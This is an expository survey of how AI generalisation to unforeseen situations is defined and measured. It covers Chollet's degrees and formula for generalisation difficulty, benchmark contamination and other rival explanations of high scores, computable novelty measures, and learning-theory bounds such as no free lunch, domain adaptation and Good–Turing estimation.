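# Broad and narrow generalisation in AI: adapting to the unforeseen, and what would count as evidence of it

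## From fixed-task systems to broad generalisation

In artificial intelligence, generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations that differ from those it has met before. The idea is older than machine learning, since statisticians already wanted to know how well a model would do on data outside the sample they had fitted it to. Any useful learning system generalises a little. A spam filter, for example, has to recognise messages that were not in its training data, because spammers write new ones every day. This is narrow generalisation, because the new messages look much like the old ones and the filter's makers knew that more would come. A household robot whose makers thought only of cups and kettles would need broad generalisation to cope with a parrot loose in the kitchen.

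For decades AI researchers mostly built machines for fixed tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how the field tests its systems, Hernández-Orallo (2014) remarked that it was the research team who beat Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer. Whenever a machine succeeds at any task, one can ask whether it adapted to something new or whether its training or its developers had already covered the case.

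### The degrees of generalisation

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) set out terms for this range that later work still uses. It starts with systems that do not generalise at all. One example is a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe by searching every possible continuation of the game. It may never have encountered a particular board before, but the board involves no uncertainty for the program or its programmer. Another example is a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness. The proof covers every list of integers in advance, so even a list the algorithm has never sorted involves no uncertainty.

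Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases drawn from a known distribution, for one task or a fixed set of tasks. Chollet's example is an image classifier that learns from many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then labels pictures it has not seen. It needs many pictures because the training examples must sample the distribution densely enough that a new picture always falls close to some old ones.

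Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee, without further human help. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have it. So would a robot that could pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test by entering a random kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Both examples are limited to one domain, driving or housework, but nobody can list in advance all the situations that will arise within it.

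Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks, across an open range of domains, that share only abstract features with past experience. Humans, and possibly some other animals, were the only examples Chollet could give. He added that human generality is limited. People are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three and effectively helpless in four. He considered a further degree, universality, which would cover any task possible in our universe, but rejected it as a goal for AI.

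In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which publishes puzzle tests for AI, gave a somewhat more favourable assessment in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It granted that models which reason at length before answering can adapt to tasks some way from their training data, but only with extensive knowledge of the domain.

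### What was foreseen, and by whom

Chollet describes local generalisation as adaptation to known unknowns, and the wider degrees as adaptation to unknown unknowns. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made these phrases famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002, quoted in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018). A known unknown is a variation whose kind somebody anticipated, though not its exact value. For example, the developers of a self-driving car know that pedestrians will step into the road, but not when or how fast. An unknown unknown is a situation of a kind that nobody anticipated. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) explains that some engineers of mobile-phone networks make a similar distinction between a merely robust network, which withstands the disturbances its designers planned for, and a resilient one, which also withstands events that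 no designer could have predicted.

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) argued that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, for two reasons. First, the list of things that can go wrong has no end. To start, a car engine needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe, and one can always think of another condition. Second, the error rate in machine learning grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of every aspect of the world would need an impossibly large training set.

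Dietterich uses "unknown unknowns" to mean whatever the system's own models leave out, while Chollet uses it to mean what the system's creators could not foresee. A hazard can fit one definition but not the other if a developer knows of it and either leaves it out of the model or quietly writes in the response.

To deal with such cases, Chollet distinguishes two standards. System-centric generalisation is success on situations that the system has not met. An engineer measures it by training a classifier on one set of images and counting its errors on another. Developer-aware generalisation is success on situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. If the engineer instead studies some sample images and writes fixed rules for telling them apart, the program has learned nothing, and every image is new to it, including the samples. A fair test therefore has to use images that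 the engineer did not study either. This standard treats the developer as part of the system under test, so any knowledge the developer built in counts as preparation. Chollet thinks humans do well by both standards, because people today handle situations that no earlier human met during the evolution of the species.

Most experiments use another vocabulary, from probability theory. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. In a toy example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model learns to transform the string APPL in two steps. It moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, giving NCCY, and then moves the first letter to the end, giving CCYN. A test on APPL is in-distribution. A test on PALP, which puts familiar letters in a new order, is an intermediate case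 that the paper labels compositional. A test on APPY is out-of-distribution because Y was not among the training inputs.

An in-distribution test may not distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that has learned which tokens (the units of text that a model processes) usually fill which roles in the rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied the strength of these pairings in training, then reversed them at test time. Models with a small vocabulary of 100 tokens did well if their training had contained no fixed pairings, since the reversal then changed nothing, but failed if training had tied tokens to roles completely. Models with a larger vocabulary passed either way, which suggests that more varied data had led them to learn the rule itself. A test that kept the old pairings could not have shown which models had learned the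 rule.

It is hard to say which data are out-of-distribution for large language models, because their training data are so vast. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by using a model trained from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typing errors. The researchers then added typing errors to the test stories. This guaranteed that the test data were new to the model, but the researchers knew in advance how they would differ. An out-of-distribution test can therefore meet the system-centric standard without containing anything its designers did not foresee.

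### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A skill, in Chollet's usage, is competence at a particular task. An ability is what lets a system acquire skills, including skills at tasks that were unknown to it and to its developers. In humans the two go together. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. A machine may have acquired the same skill without a broad ability to learn, so its skill at chess is not good evidence that it could learn other tasks.

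According to Chollet, developers can increase a system's skill without improving its generalisation, either by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. He illustrates the second with a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each, and answers any new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. The table generalises only a short, fixed distance from each stored situation, however many entries it has. Yet with enough entries it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. He saw the same pattern in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

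If one only wants a chess machine, skill at chess is the right measure, and Chollet agrees that adding data is then a fair strategy. But he objects to treating that skill as evidence of broader ability. He proposed instead to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account built-in knowledge, experience and generalisation difficulty. Generalisation difficulty is roughly the share of a task's solution that the training situations do not already supply.

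An older version of the contrast starts with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who in 1968 defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Hernández-Orallo contrasted this definition, which is about skill, with the aim of building machines that can carry out tasks that are new to them and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet presents this aim as a paraphrase of John McCarthy, another founder, but Hernández-Orallo offers it as a step beyond McCarthy's definition, and McCarthy's own writing supports Hernández-Orallo. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1986 text based on a 1971 lecture, McCarthy did complain that AI programs lacked generality, since a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it from the beginning. But the remedy he hoped for was a database of common-sense facts that any program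 could consult. He knew that such facts are hard to write down, because a rule like "birds can fly" has an open-ended list of exceptions, including penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) came closer to the modern view by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter explained that the agent must deal with possibilities nobody can fully anticipate. An intelligent agent may therefore do worse than a specialised one in any given environment, at least until it has had time to learn. The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge and procedures already learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

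### Doing many things and adapting to new ones

Adaptation is different from breadth, though the two are easy to confuse. A system may do many things because its developers prepared it for each one. Hernández-Orallo calls the crude version of this the "big switch", in which a robot looks at the table, detects a chess board or a bridge game, and starts the matching program. Adding a thousand more programs would make the robot more useful but no better at a game that nobody had programmed. Conversely, a self-driving car that coped with every strange event on the road would be adapting to the unforeseen, even though it could only drive.

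Definitions of general intelligence often don't separate breadth of skill from the ability to adapt. Those sampled in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) include one that equates intelligence with doing well at a broad range of tasks and another that refers to adaptive behaviour. Some recent scales grade breadth alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, with five levels of generality that depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse they are. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting definitions based on breadth. Definitions based on learning have a similar weakness if they don't specify what learning requires, since sufficiently broad pretraining (the initial training of a model on a huge body of data) can simulate it. Benchmarks with many tasks have the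 same problem. Chollet observed that developers know the tasks in advance and can practise for all of them, so a benchmark with more tasks still measures skill.

If somebody can list in advance the skills a system will need, having all of them seems to be enough, and how the system got them hardly matters. Breadth of this kind falls short when the list cannot be completed, as in working out why a car won't start, where the cause could be something as unforeseen as a potato in the tail pipe.

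Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, distinguish definitions of general intelligence that require a system to do tasks from those that require it to learn them. They favour learning, which has a natural measure in the speed of adaptation to a new task, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing list of benchmarks. They also deny that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers play far better, which in their view shows how narrow the human range is. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that under real limits of time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible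 problems. Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". It doesn't undermine the idea of degrees of generalisation, which concern how far a task is from what a system was prepared for. A creature that can handle only a tiny fraction of conceivable problems can still handle some that are far from those it was prepared for.

### Rival explanations of a good score

A test score measures how often a system succeeded. The same score could come from a lookup table, a clever engineer's work, or a system that figured out something new. A rival explanation accounts for a good score without assuming that the system adapted to anything new. The four main rival explanations are contamination, dense coverage, a supplied strategy and exhaustive search.

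Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data, which can let a system recall an answer instead of working it out. *PotARCin* (2026) examined how models solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The researchers used the public training puzzles but advised caution about the results, because OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on those puzzles. They therefore also wrote new puzzles that no model had seen. They then published the new puzzles, so later models may be trained on them.

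Training data can cover a test densely without containing any leaked items. If the data include enough close relatives of the test items, local generalisation is enough to solve the test. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple method for achieving this: have a model invent puzzles of the right family, solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with its first two sets of puzzles, by design or by accident. Part of its evidence is a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and did not mention the test, yet in its reasoning the model referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC puzzles assign to them. This is good evidence that ARC material was well represented in training, but it does not show how densely the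 training covered the family of puzzles or how much of the score came from that coverage. Keeping the test items secret offers little protection against dense coverage if they resemble the public ones.

A supplied strategy is one that the developers worked out themselves. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average, as Hernández-Orallo recounts. They had seen those kinds of test beforehand and programmed for them. They used the result to argue that a program can pass IQ tests without being intelligent. With current models the strategy may be in the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 on small video games that come without instructions. On a variant of one game it scored 0.0%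 alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The model could evidently read the screen and carry out a plan, so on the game where it succeeded, it had lacked the strategy that the researchers supplied.

Exhaustive search works like the tic-tac-toe program, but on a larger scale. In 2020 the winner of the first competition on ARC puzzles solved about 20% of the hidden ones by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) applied a similar method to the foundation's video games. The program had no training. It kept a map of the game states it had reached, tried actions systematically, and solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in a preview of the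 test, well ahead of agents based on leading language models at the time. Exhaustive search is the least clear-cut of the four, because search is also one of the ways a system can adapt while it works on a task. A system is adapting if it uses each failed attempt to revise its model of the rules, rather than just ruling that attempt out. Both kinds of system may finish the level, but the number of attempts they need often shows which is which.

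## Measuring how new a task is to a system

Whether a system adapted to something new depends on how much of the solution it already had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet tried to quantify this using algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs.

### Algorithmic complexity

The algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. Chollet writes H(s) for the complexity of a string s.

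Relative complexity, written H(s | t), is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input. Suppose t is a long novel and s is the same novel with one character renamed. H(s) is large, but H(s | t) is tiny, since the program only needs to replace one name. If t were a telephone directory, it would be no help, so H(s | t) would be about the same as H(s). Programs are strings too, so relative complexity can also measure how much of one program another supplies.

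### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's formalism, a task generates situations, scores the responses to them and returns feedback. Chess is a task, and a board position is a situation. An intelligent system produces a skill program, which responds to the situations in that one task. The system then uses the feedback to update itself. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. The formalism thus distinguishes a program's skill at a task from the system's ability to acquire skills.

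The curriculum is the full record of the situations, responses and feedback in training. During the evaluation that follows, the intelligent system no longer takes part, and a single fixed skill program responds to a new series of situations. The program counts as a solution if its score reaches a chosen threshold. The threshold matters because a much shorter program may be enough for a mediocre score.

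### Generalisation difficulty

Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and TrainSol the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then

generalisation difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

The numerator is the information still needed to write Sol once TrainSol is known. The difficulty is 0 if the simplest rule that fits the training situations also passes the evaluation, and close to 1 if that rule doesn't help. Chollet describes the ratio as the fraction of the solution "explained" by the training solution, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula is the version to follow, since Chollet also says that a task has zero difficulty when the training solution is good enough for evaluation.

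He illustrates the idea with three labelled points on a line: −6 is labelled "no", and 1 and 3 are labelled "yes". The shortest rule that fits is something like "yes if the number is positive". This rule fails if the evaluation includes −1 and the right answer is "yes". A nearest-neighbour program, which gives each new point the label of the closest known point, succeeds because −1 is closer to 1 than to −6. This program is longer because it has to store all three points. The shortest rule leaves out their exact positions, which aren't needed to explain the training labels but matter in this evaluation. The nearest-neighbour program would have failed if the right answer for −1 had been "no". But a system that always used the simplest rule consistent with its training would do well only on tasks with zero difficulty.

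This first version of the formula takes no account of what the system knew before training. The developer-aware version does:

developer-aware difficulty = H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol)

The initial system is everything in place when training on the task begins, including any knowledge the developers wrote in. Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and 80 of these bits are still missing after training. The system-centric difficulty is then 0.8. If the initial system supplies 70 of the missing bits, only 10 remain, and the developer-aware difficulty is 0.1. For a second system that starts with nothing useful, the developer-aware difficulty is 0.8. The task is much newer to the second system than to the first, even though both had the same training and would get the same score if they passed.

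### Priors, experience and the final formula

Chollet defines a system's priors for a task as the share of the solution that the initial system supplies:

priors = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) / H(Sol)

A system's priors for a task include only knowledge that is relevant to that task. A system that contained an entire encyclopaedia would have priors of zero for a task that the encyclopaedia didn't help with.

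Experience is the relevant information that arrives during training. At each step, one works out how much the new data would reduce the missing part of the solution, given what the system knows at that moment:

H(Sol | current system) − H(Sol | current system, new data)

One then adds up these amounts over the whole curriculum and divides by H(Sol). Irrelevant data and data the system has already absorbed add nothing. But useful data count again if the system fails to absorb them and has to see them again, so a slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one.

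The final formula combines these quantities. For one task and one curriculum, a successful system earns

skill × developer-aware difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet sums this ratio over the curricula that bring the system to the threshold, weighting each by its probability. He then averages over the tasks in the chosen scope, weighting each by how much one values skill at it. Legg and Hutter's measure also adds up an agent's performance across environments, but it doesn't divide by the agent's priors and experience.

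In the 100-bit example, suppose both systems succeed, the skill term is 1, and the training data give each system exactly the bits it lacked. The data can supply more than the 20 bits in TrainSol because, like the points on the line, they contain details that the shortest rule leaves out.

| | System with a head start | System without one |
|---|---|---|
| System-centric difficulty | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Developer-aware difficulty | 0.1 | 0.8 |
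| Priors | 0.7 | 0 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 1 |
| Credit for the task | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the second system had learned nothing from the data until it saw all of it a second time, its experience would be 2 and its credit 0.4. The formula does not include computing time, though Chollet mentions it as a possible addition. A system that finds its solution by a vast blind search therefore loses no credit for the search itself.

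### Objections to the formalism

In *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue between a logician and a former student, Gurevich (2024) argued that the formalism is in one sense unsound, because algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language. A record of a million coin flips needs about a million bits in an ordinary language, but one could add a short command that prints exactly that record. Theorists usually tolerate this because changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed constant. In a ratio, however, the constant can matter a lot. Gurevich imagined a task with 1 bit in the numerator and 100 in the denominator, so that its difficulty is 1/100. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, the ratio is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task counts as almost entirely new instead of nearly known.

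The student in the dialogue replies that one could fix a single language with as little built in as possible, and the logician agrees, at least in principle. The choice of language does the most harm when solutions are short, as they are for small puzzles. A constant of a thousand bits hardly changes the ratio for a solution of a billion bits, but can change it greatly for a solution of a hundred. For example, the solution to a grid puzzle may be very short in a language that has a command for rotating shapes, and several times longer in one that doesn't.

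Even in a fixed language, no algorithm can compute algorithmic complexity for every string, and Gurevich points out that none can approximate it to within a fixed error either. One can still find a program that works, and its length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But generalisation difficulty is one complexity divided by another, so if both are only upper limits, the result may be too high or too low.

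Gurevich also objected that Chollet proves no theorems with his formulas, and concluded that algorithmic information theory inspired the approach but is not its foundation. Practice so far supports this, as ARC Prize quotes Chollet's definition of intelligence in words rather than formulas, and *ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by counting a player's actions instead of bits.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010, told Gurevich that Chollet does have a model, but asked which real phenomenon it corresponds to, since no model is likely to match the broad everyday idea of intelligence. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes a rival definition under which a frozen language model, unable to learn anything, is still intelligent in a domain where its answers are consistently right. The paper treats the speed of acquiring skills as a separate dimension.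 Both objections are to the final formula as a definition of intelligence, so generalisation difficulty could still be a good account of how new a task is.

### Computable versions of difficulty

Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, criticised Chollet's framework for offering no quantitative measure of generalisation difficulty. They proposed measuring it by the distance between programs. Each solution is a diagram of connected building blocks, and a task is difficult if its reference solution is far from the nearest solutions in the training curriculum. This distance is easy to compute, but only if somebody knows the whole curriculum and has a reference solution for every task. A familiar task can also look new, because two very different programs can solve the same task. They restricted the set of building blocks to make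 this less common.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, stayed closer to Chollet's idea. They asked what proportion of the rules that fit the training data, out of a very large space of possible rules, also do well on the test. The difficulty is the negative logarithm of that proportion. If one in 1,024 of the fitting rules generalises, picking out a good one takes 10 more bits of information.

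With several simplifying assumptions, Boopathy and colleagues estimated about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs to classify, and about 10¹⁴⁵ for Omniglot, in which the system sees 20 handwritten characters once each and must then recognise new examples. No computer could store that much information. The figures are so large because the space of rules is, and they say the measure is not meant to be quantitatively precise. Choosing a different space would change the result, much as choosing a different language changes the result of Chollet's measure. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) later extended the calculation to more general spaces, so that researchers can choose one that suits the context.

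This kind of difficulty depends only on the task and the training data, so it corresponds to the system-centric formula. A high value means that good performance requires a lot of built-in knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the system under test had that knowledge. Boopathy and colleagues estimated how much built-in knowledge various image classifiers contribute. However, they derived those estimates from the classifiers' test scores, so the estimates can't explain the scores.

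### What a trained model already supplies

Chollet's formalism is hardest to apply to a model trained on much of the internet. Suppose such a model sees three examples of a puzzle and solves a fourth. If the curriculum is just the three examples, the initial system is the trained model, and all its relevant knowledge counts as priors. If the curriculum also includes pretraining, the initial system is an untrained network with its training code, and the same knowledge counts as experience. The knowledge enters the denominator either way. But if pretraining is included, TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the entire training corpus, and nobody knows what that program is.

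On the first reading, researchers can measure part of what is missing. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defined the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and looked at how short the program can be if it has access to a trained model. The length with model access is H(Sol | initial system) in Chollet's notation. They searched for short programs by compressing a prompt, compressing a few training examples on which the program then trains the model, and storing a small set of extra weights.

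One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models they used solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2%. This gain depended on pretraining. With a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, the best score they could reach was 67.6% after pretraining but 1.1% starting from random weights.

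These lengths have the weaknesses that Gurevich described. The reference machine is a Python interpreter, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count its libraries towards a program's length. They could not estimate the denominator, H(Sol), which is the length of the shortest program without a model, so one can't calculate the model's priors as a fraction. A short program also doesn't show why the model needed so little help. After further training by their developers, the models reached nearly their best scores with programs of about 10,000 bits. That training included GSM8K's training problems, which could partly explain the result.

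Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reported an even smaller adjustment. They brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives the model's original score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83%. They hypothesise that a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is focused on what matters, while a worked solution also contains many irrelevant details that the model has to absorb.

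Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had almost everything it needed. What it had might have been a general ability to reason about quantities or a memory of very similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen models may have seen such problems in pretraining. The 26 bytes are also only the size of the result, which the training procedure found by going through thousands of problems several times.

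The nearest practical measure of experience is excess description length, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) defined in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Just before a model trains on each example, its predictions determine how many bits it would take to encode the right answer. An answer the model confidently predicted takes almost no bits, and a surprising answer takes many. The excess is the total over the first pass through the data, minus the bits the fully trained model would need to encode the same number of new examples. If 100 yes-or-no answers take 40 bits during training, and the final model needs 0.1 bits for each new answer, or 10 bits per hundred, the excess is 30 bits. This is the information the model absorbed that also helps with new cases. If the answers are random, the excess is close to zero, because learning one answer does not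 help to predict the next.

This measure differs from Chollet's experience, which counts useful information the system received even if it failed to absorb it. But one can calculate this measure from ordinary training records. Donoway and colleagues want to use it to tell whether fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, teaches a model an ability or only brings out one it already had. Two models may score equally poorly before fine-tuning, though one lacks the ability and the other has it in a form that ordinary prompts don't reach. The second should need to absorb far fewer bits. Some of the bits may only reflect the model learning the answer format, so a raw total can overstate how much it learned about the task.

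### Comparing tasks with each other and with training data

*ARC-AGI-3* uses program length in a simpler way, to check that its games differ enough from one another. Two games count as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. This avoids the search for a perfectly short program, but the threshold is lenient. Suppose two games need 100 lines of code each and share 80 of them. A joint program needs 120 lines, which is more than half of 200, so the games pass as different. If one game needs 100 lines and the other needs only 20 of those same lines, the joint program needs 100. This is more than half of 120, so the pair passes even though the longer solution contains the shorter one. If the separate programs are already about as short as they can be, the check therefore catches little except near-duplicates. It also compares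 the games only with each other. A separate rule against similarity to existing video games was meant to keep them from resembling what a model might have seen.

Other researchers compare test items directly with existing data. Many use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *InfoSynth* (2026) defines a benchmark's novelty as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from an older dataset, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is high if the new benchmark has many problems in regions where the older dataset has few. Researchers can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring problems. However, a benchmark could be far from the chosen dataset and still contain problems very similar to those in a model's training data.

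Related methods measure the novelty of a model's own writing. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines a quality score with the share of short word sequences that do not appear in the training data. The word-sequence measure would count a thoroughly reworded copy as original. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) instead searches the pretraining data by meaning, and calibrates the similarity scores against a baseline because raw scores are not directly interpretable as novelty.

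The most direct evidence about test items comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's public training data, including all its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, for semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate is a training item that may be worded quite differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In Chollet's terms, training on a semantic duplicate brings the difficulty of the test item close to zero. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written program that does the same thing.

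For each test item, they found the closest training texts by embedding and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. These figures are probably too low, because in a check against human labels the judge missed many pairs in which the training item covered only part of the test item. Ordinary filters for removing test items from training data helped little. The best removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed about 11%.

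Distance between embeddings was useful for finding candidates but did not measure preparation. Among the closest candidates for the programming problems, with a similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were duplicates, so a fair number were merely on the same topic. Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the held-out half. Training on the nearest texts that were not duplicates made almost no difference. The gain did not carry over to a related test, but the model scored so close to chance there that this is weak evidence. Even when duplicates made up only about 4 in every 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the held-out MuSR problems rose by 10 or 11 points.

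A duplicate in the training data shows that a test item was not fully new to the model, but it is much harder to show that an item was new. The search found nothing like MuSR in Olmo 3's data, but it covered only 1% of the pretraining text.

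## What theory allows when a situation was not foreseen

Learning theory offers several guarantees about how well a system is likely to handle new cases. Each depends on an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and someone has to make that assumption before the new cases arrive.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning algorithm does better than any other on cases outside its training data, if one averages over every possible way the right answers could turn out. Theorists call such results no free lunch theorems.

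Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no", and a learner has seen the labels of five. The other three labels could be any of eight combinations, all consistent with what the learner saw. Whatever the learner predicts for those three, it gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight combinations. A learner that predicts the opposite of what its training suggests gets the same average.

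Learning is still possible under the theorem, and some algorithms can still be better than others in practice. The theorem's average gives equal weight to every combination of labels, and with many inputs nearly all combinations are as patternless as a record of coin flips. But in the real world, similar things tend to behave in similar ways, and physics works the same from one day to the next. A learner that expects such regularities will beat one that doesn't, though it would do worse in a world without them.

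The theorem does rule out a guarantee without assumptions. In an unforeseen situation, much therefore depends on which regularities still hold. A robot that finds a parrot in the kitchen can still rely on gravity, but not on cups staying where people put them, because the parrot may move them.

### When the distribution changes

Suppose an engineer trains a yes-or-no classifier on one distribution, the source, and then uses it on another, the target. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published what became a standard bound on its error:

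target error ≤ source error + divergence + best joint error

The divergence term measures how much the two distributions differ, counting only differences that matter for the kind of rule the engineer is using. Two rules of that kind may disagree with each other at different rates on source data and on target data, and the divergence term is the largest gap between those rates for any pair. The best joint error is the lowest total of source error and target error that a single rule of that kind could achieve.

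Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of source images. The two rules with the largest gap disagree on 2% of source images and 12% of target images, so the divergence term is 10 points. The best single rule is wrong on 1% of source images and 2% of target images, which adds 3 points. The target error is then at most 18%. If the divergence term were 60 points, the limit would be 68%, which is not useful because tossing a coin gives an error of 50%.

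To estimate the divergence, the engineer needs examples from the target but not their labels. One method is to train a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The more accurately it separates them, the greater the divergence. Estimating the best joint error requires labelled examples from both the source and the target. A hospital that wants to use another hospital's diagnostic model can collect and label some of its own scans to estimate these terms, but nobody can collect examples of a situation that nobody has thought of.

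A low divergence is also not enough to guarantee a low error on the target. If the target images look exactly like the source images but every right answer has reversed, the divergence term is zero. Every rule that is right about an image in the source is then wrong about it in the target, so the best joint error is 100% and the bound puts no useful limit on the target error.

### Counting what has not yet appeared

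One can also estimate how often new kinds of event will occur without predicting what they will be. I. J. Good published a simple method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. The method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a self-driving car has logged 1,000 incidents, and 30 kinds occurred once each, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 3%.

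This works because an incident picked at random from the 1,000 has a 3% chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to somebody who had seen only the other 999. If all incidents come independently from the same distribution, the next one has about the same chance of being new.

Engineers can therefore learn something from the method about kinds of event they have not listed, but it measures only how much of a fixed distribution they have yet to see. If the city legalises electric scooters tomorrow, new kinds of incident may become common, but the log and the estimate will stay the same. The 3% also depends on how finely the engineers sort incidents into kinds, and it doesn't show whether the car could cope with a new kind.

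### What an adaptable agent must have learned

One can work out what a system must know if it adapts well, rather than predict how well it will do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. It can therefore be used to predict the effects of an intervention, which is a change made to a variable from outside. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases are related to symptoms.

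The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a fixed value or adding a constant to it. It also covers mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a given probability. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of that of the best possible decision.

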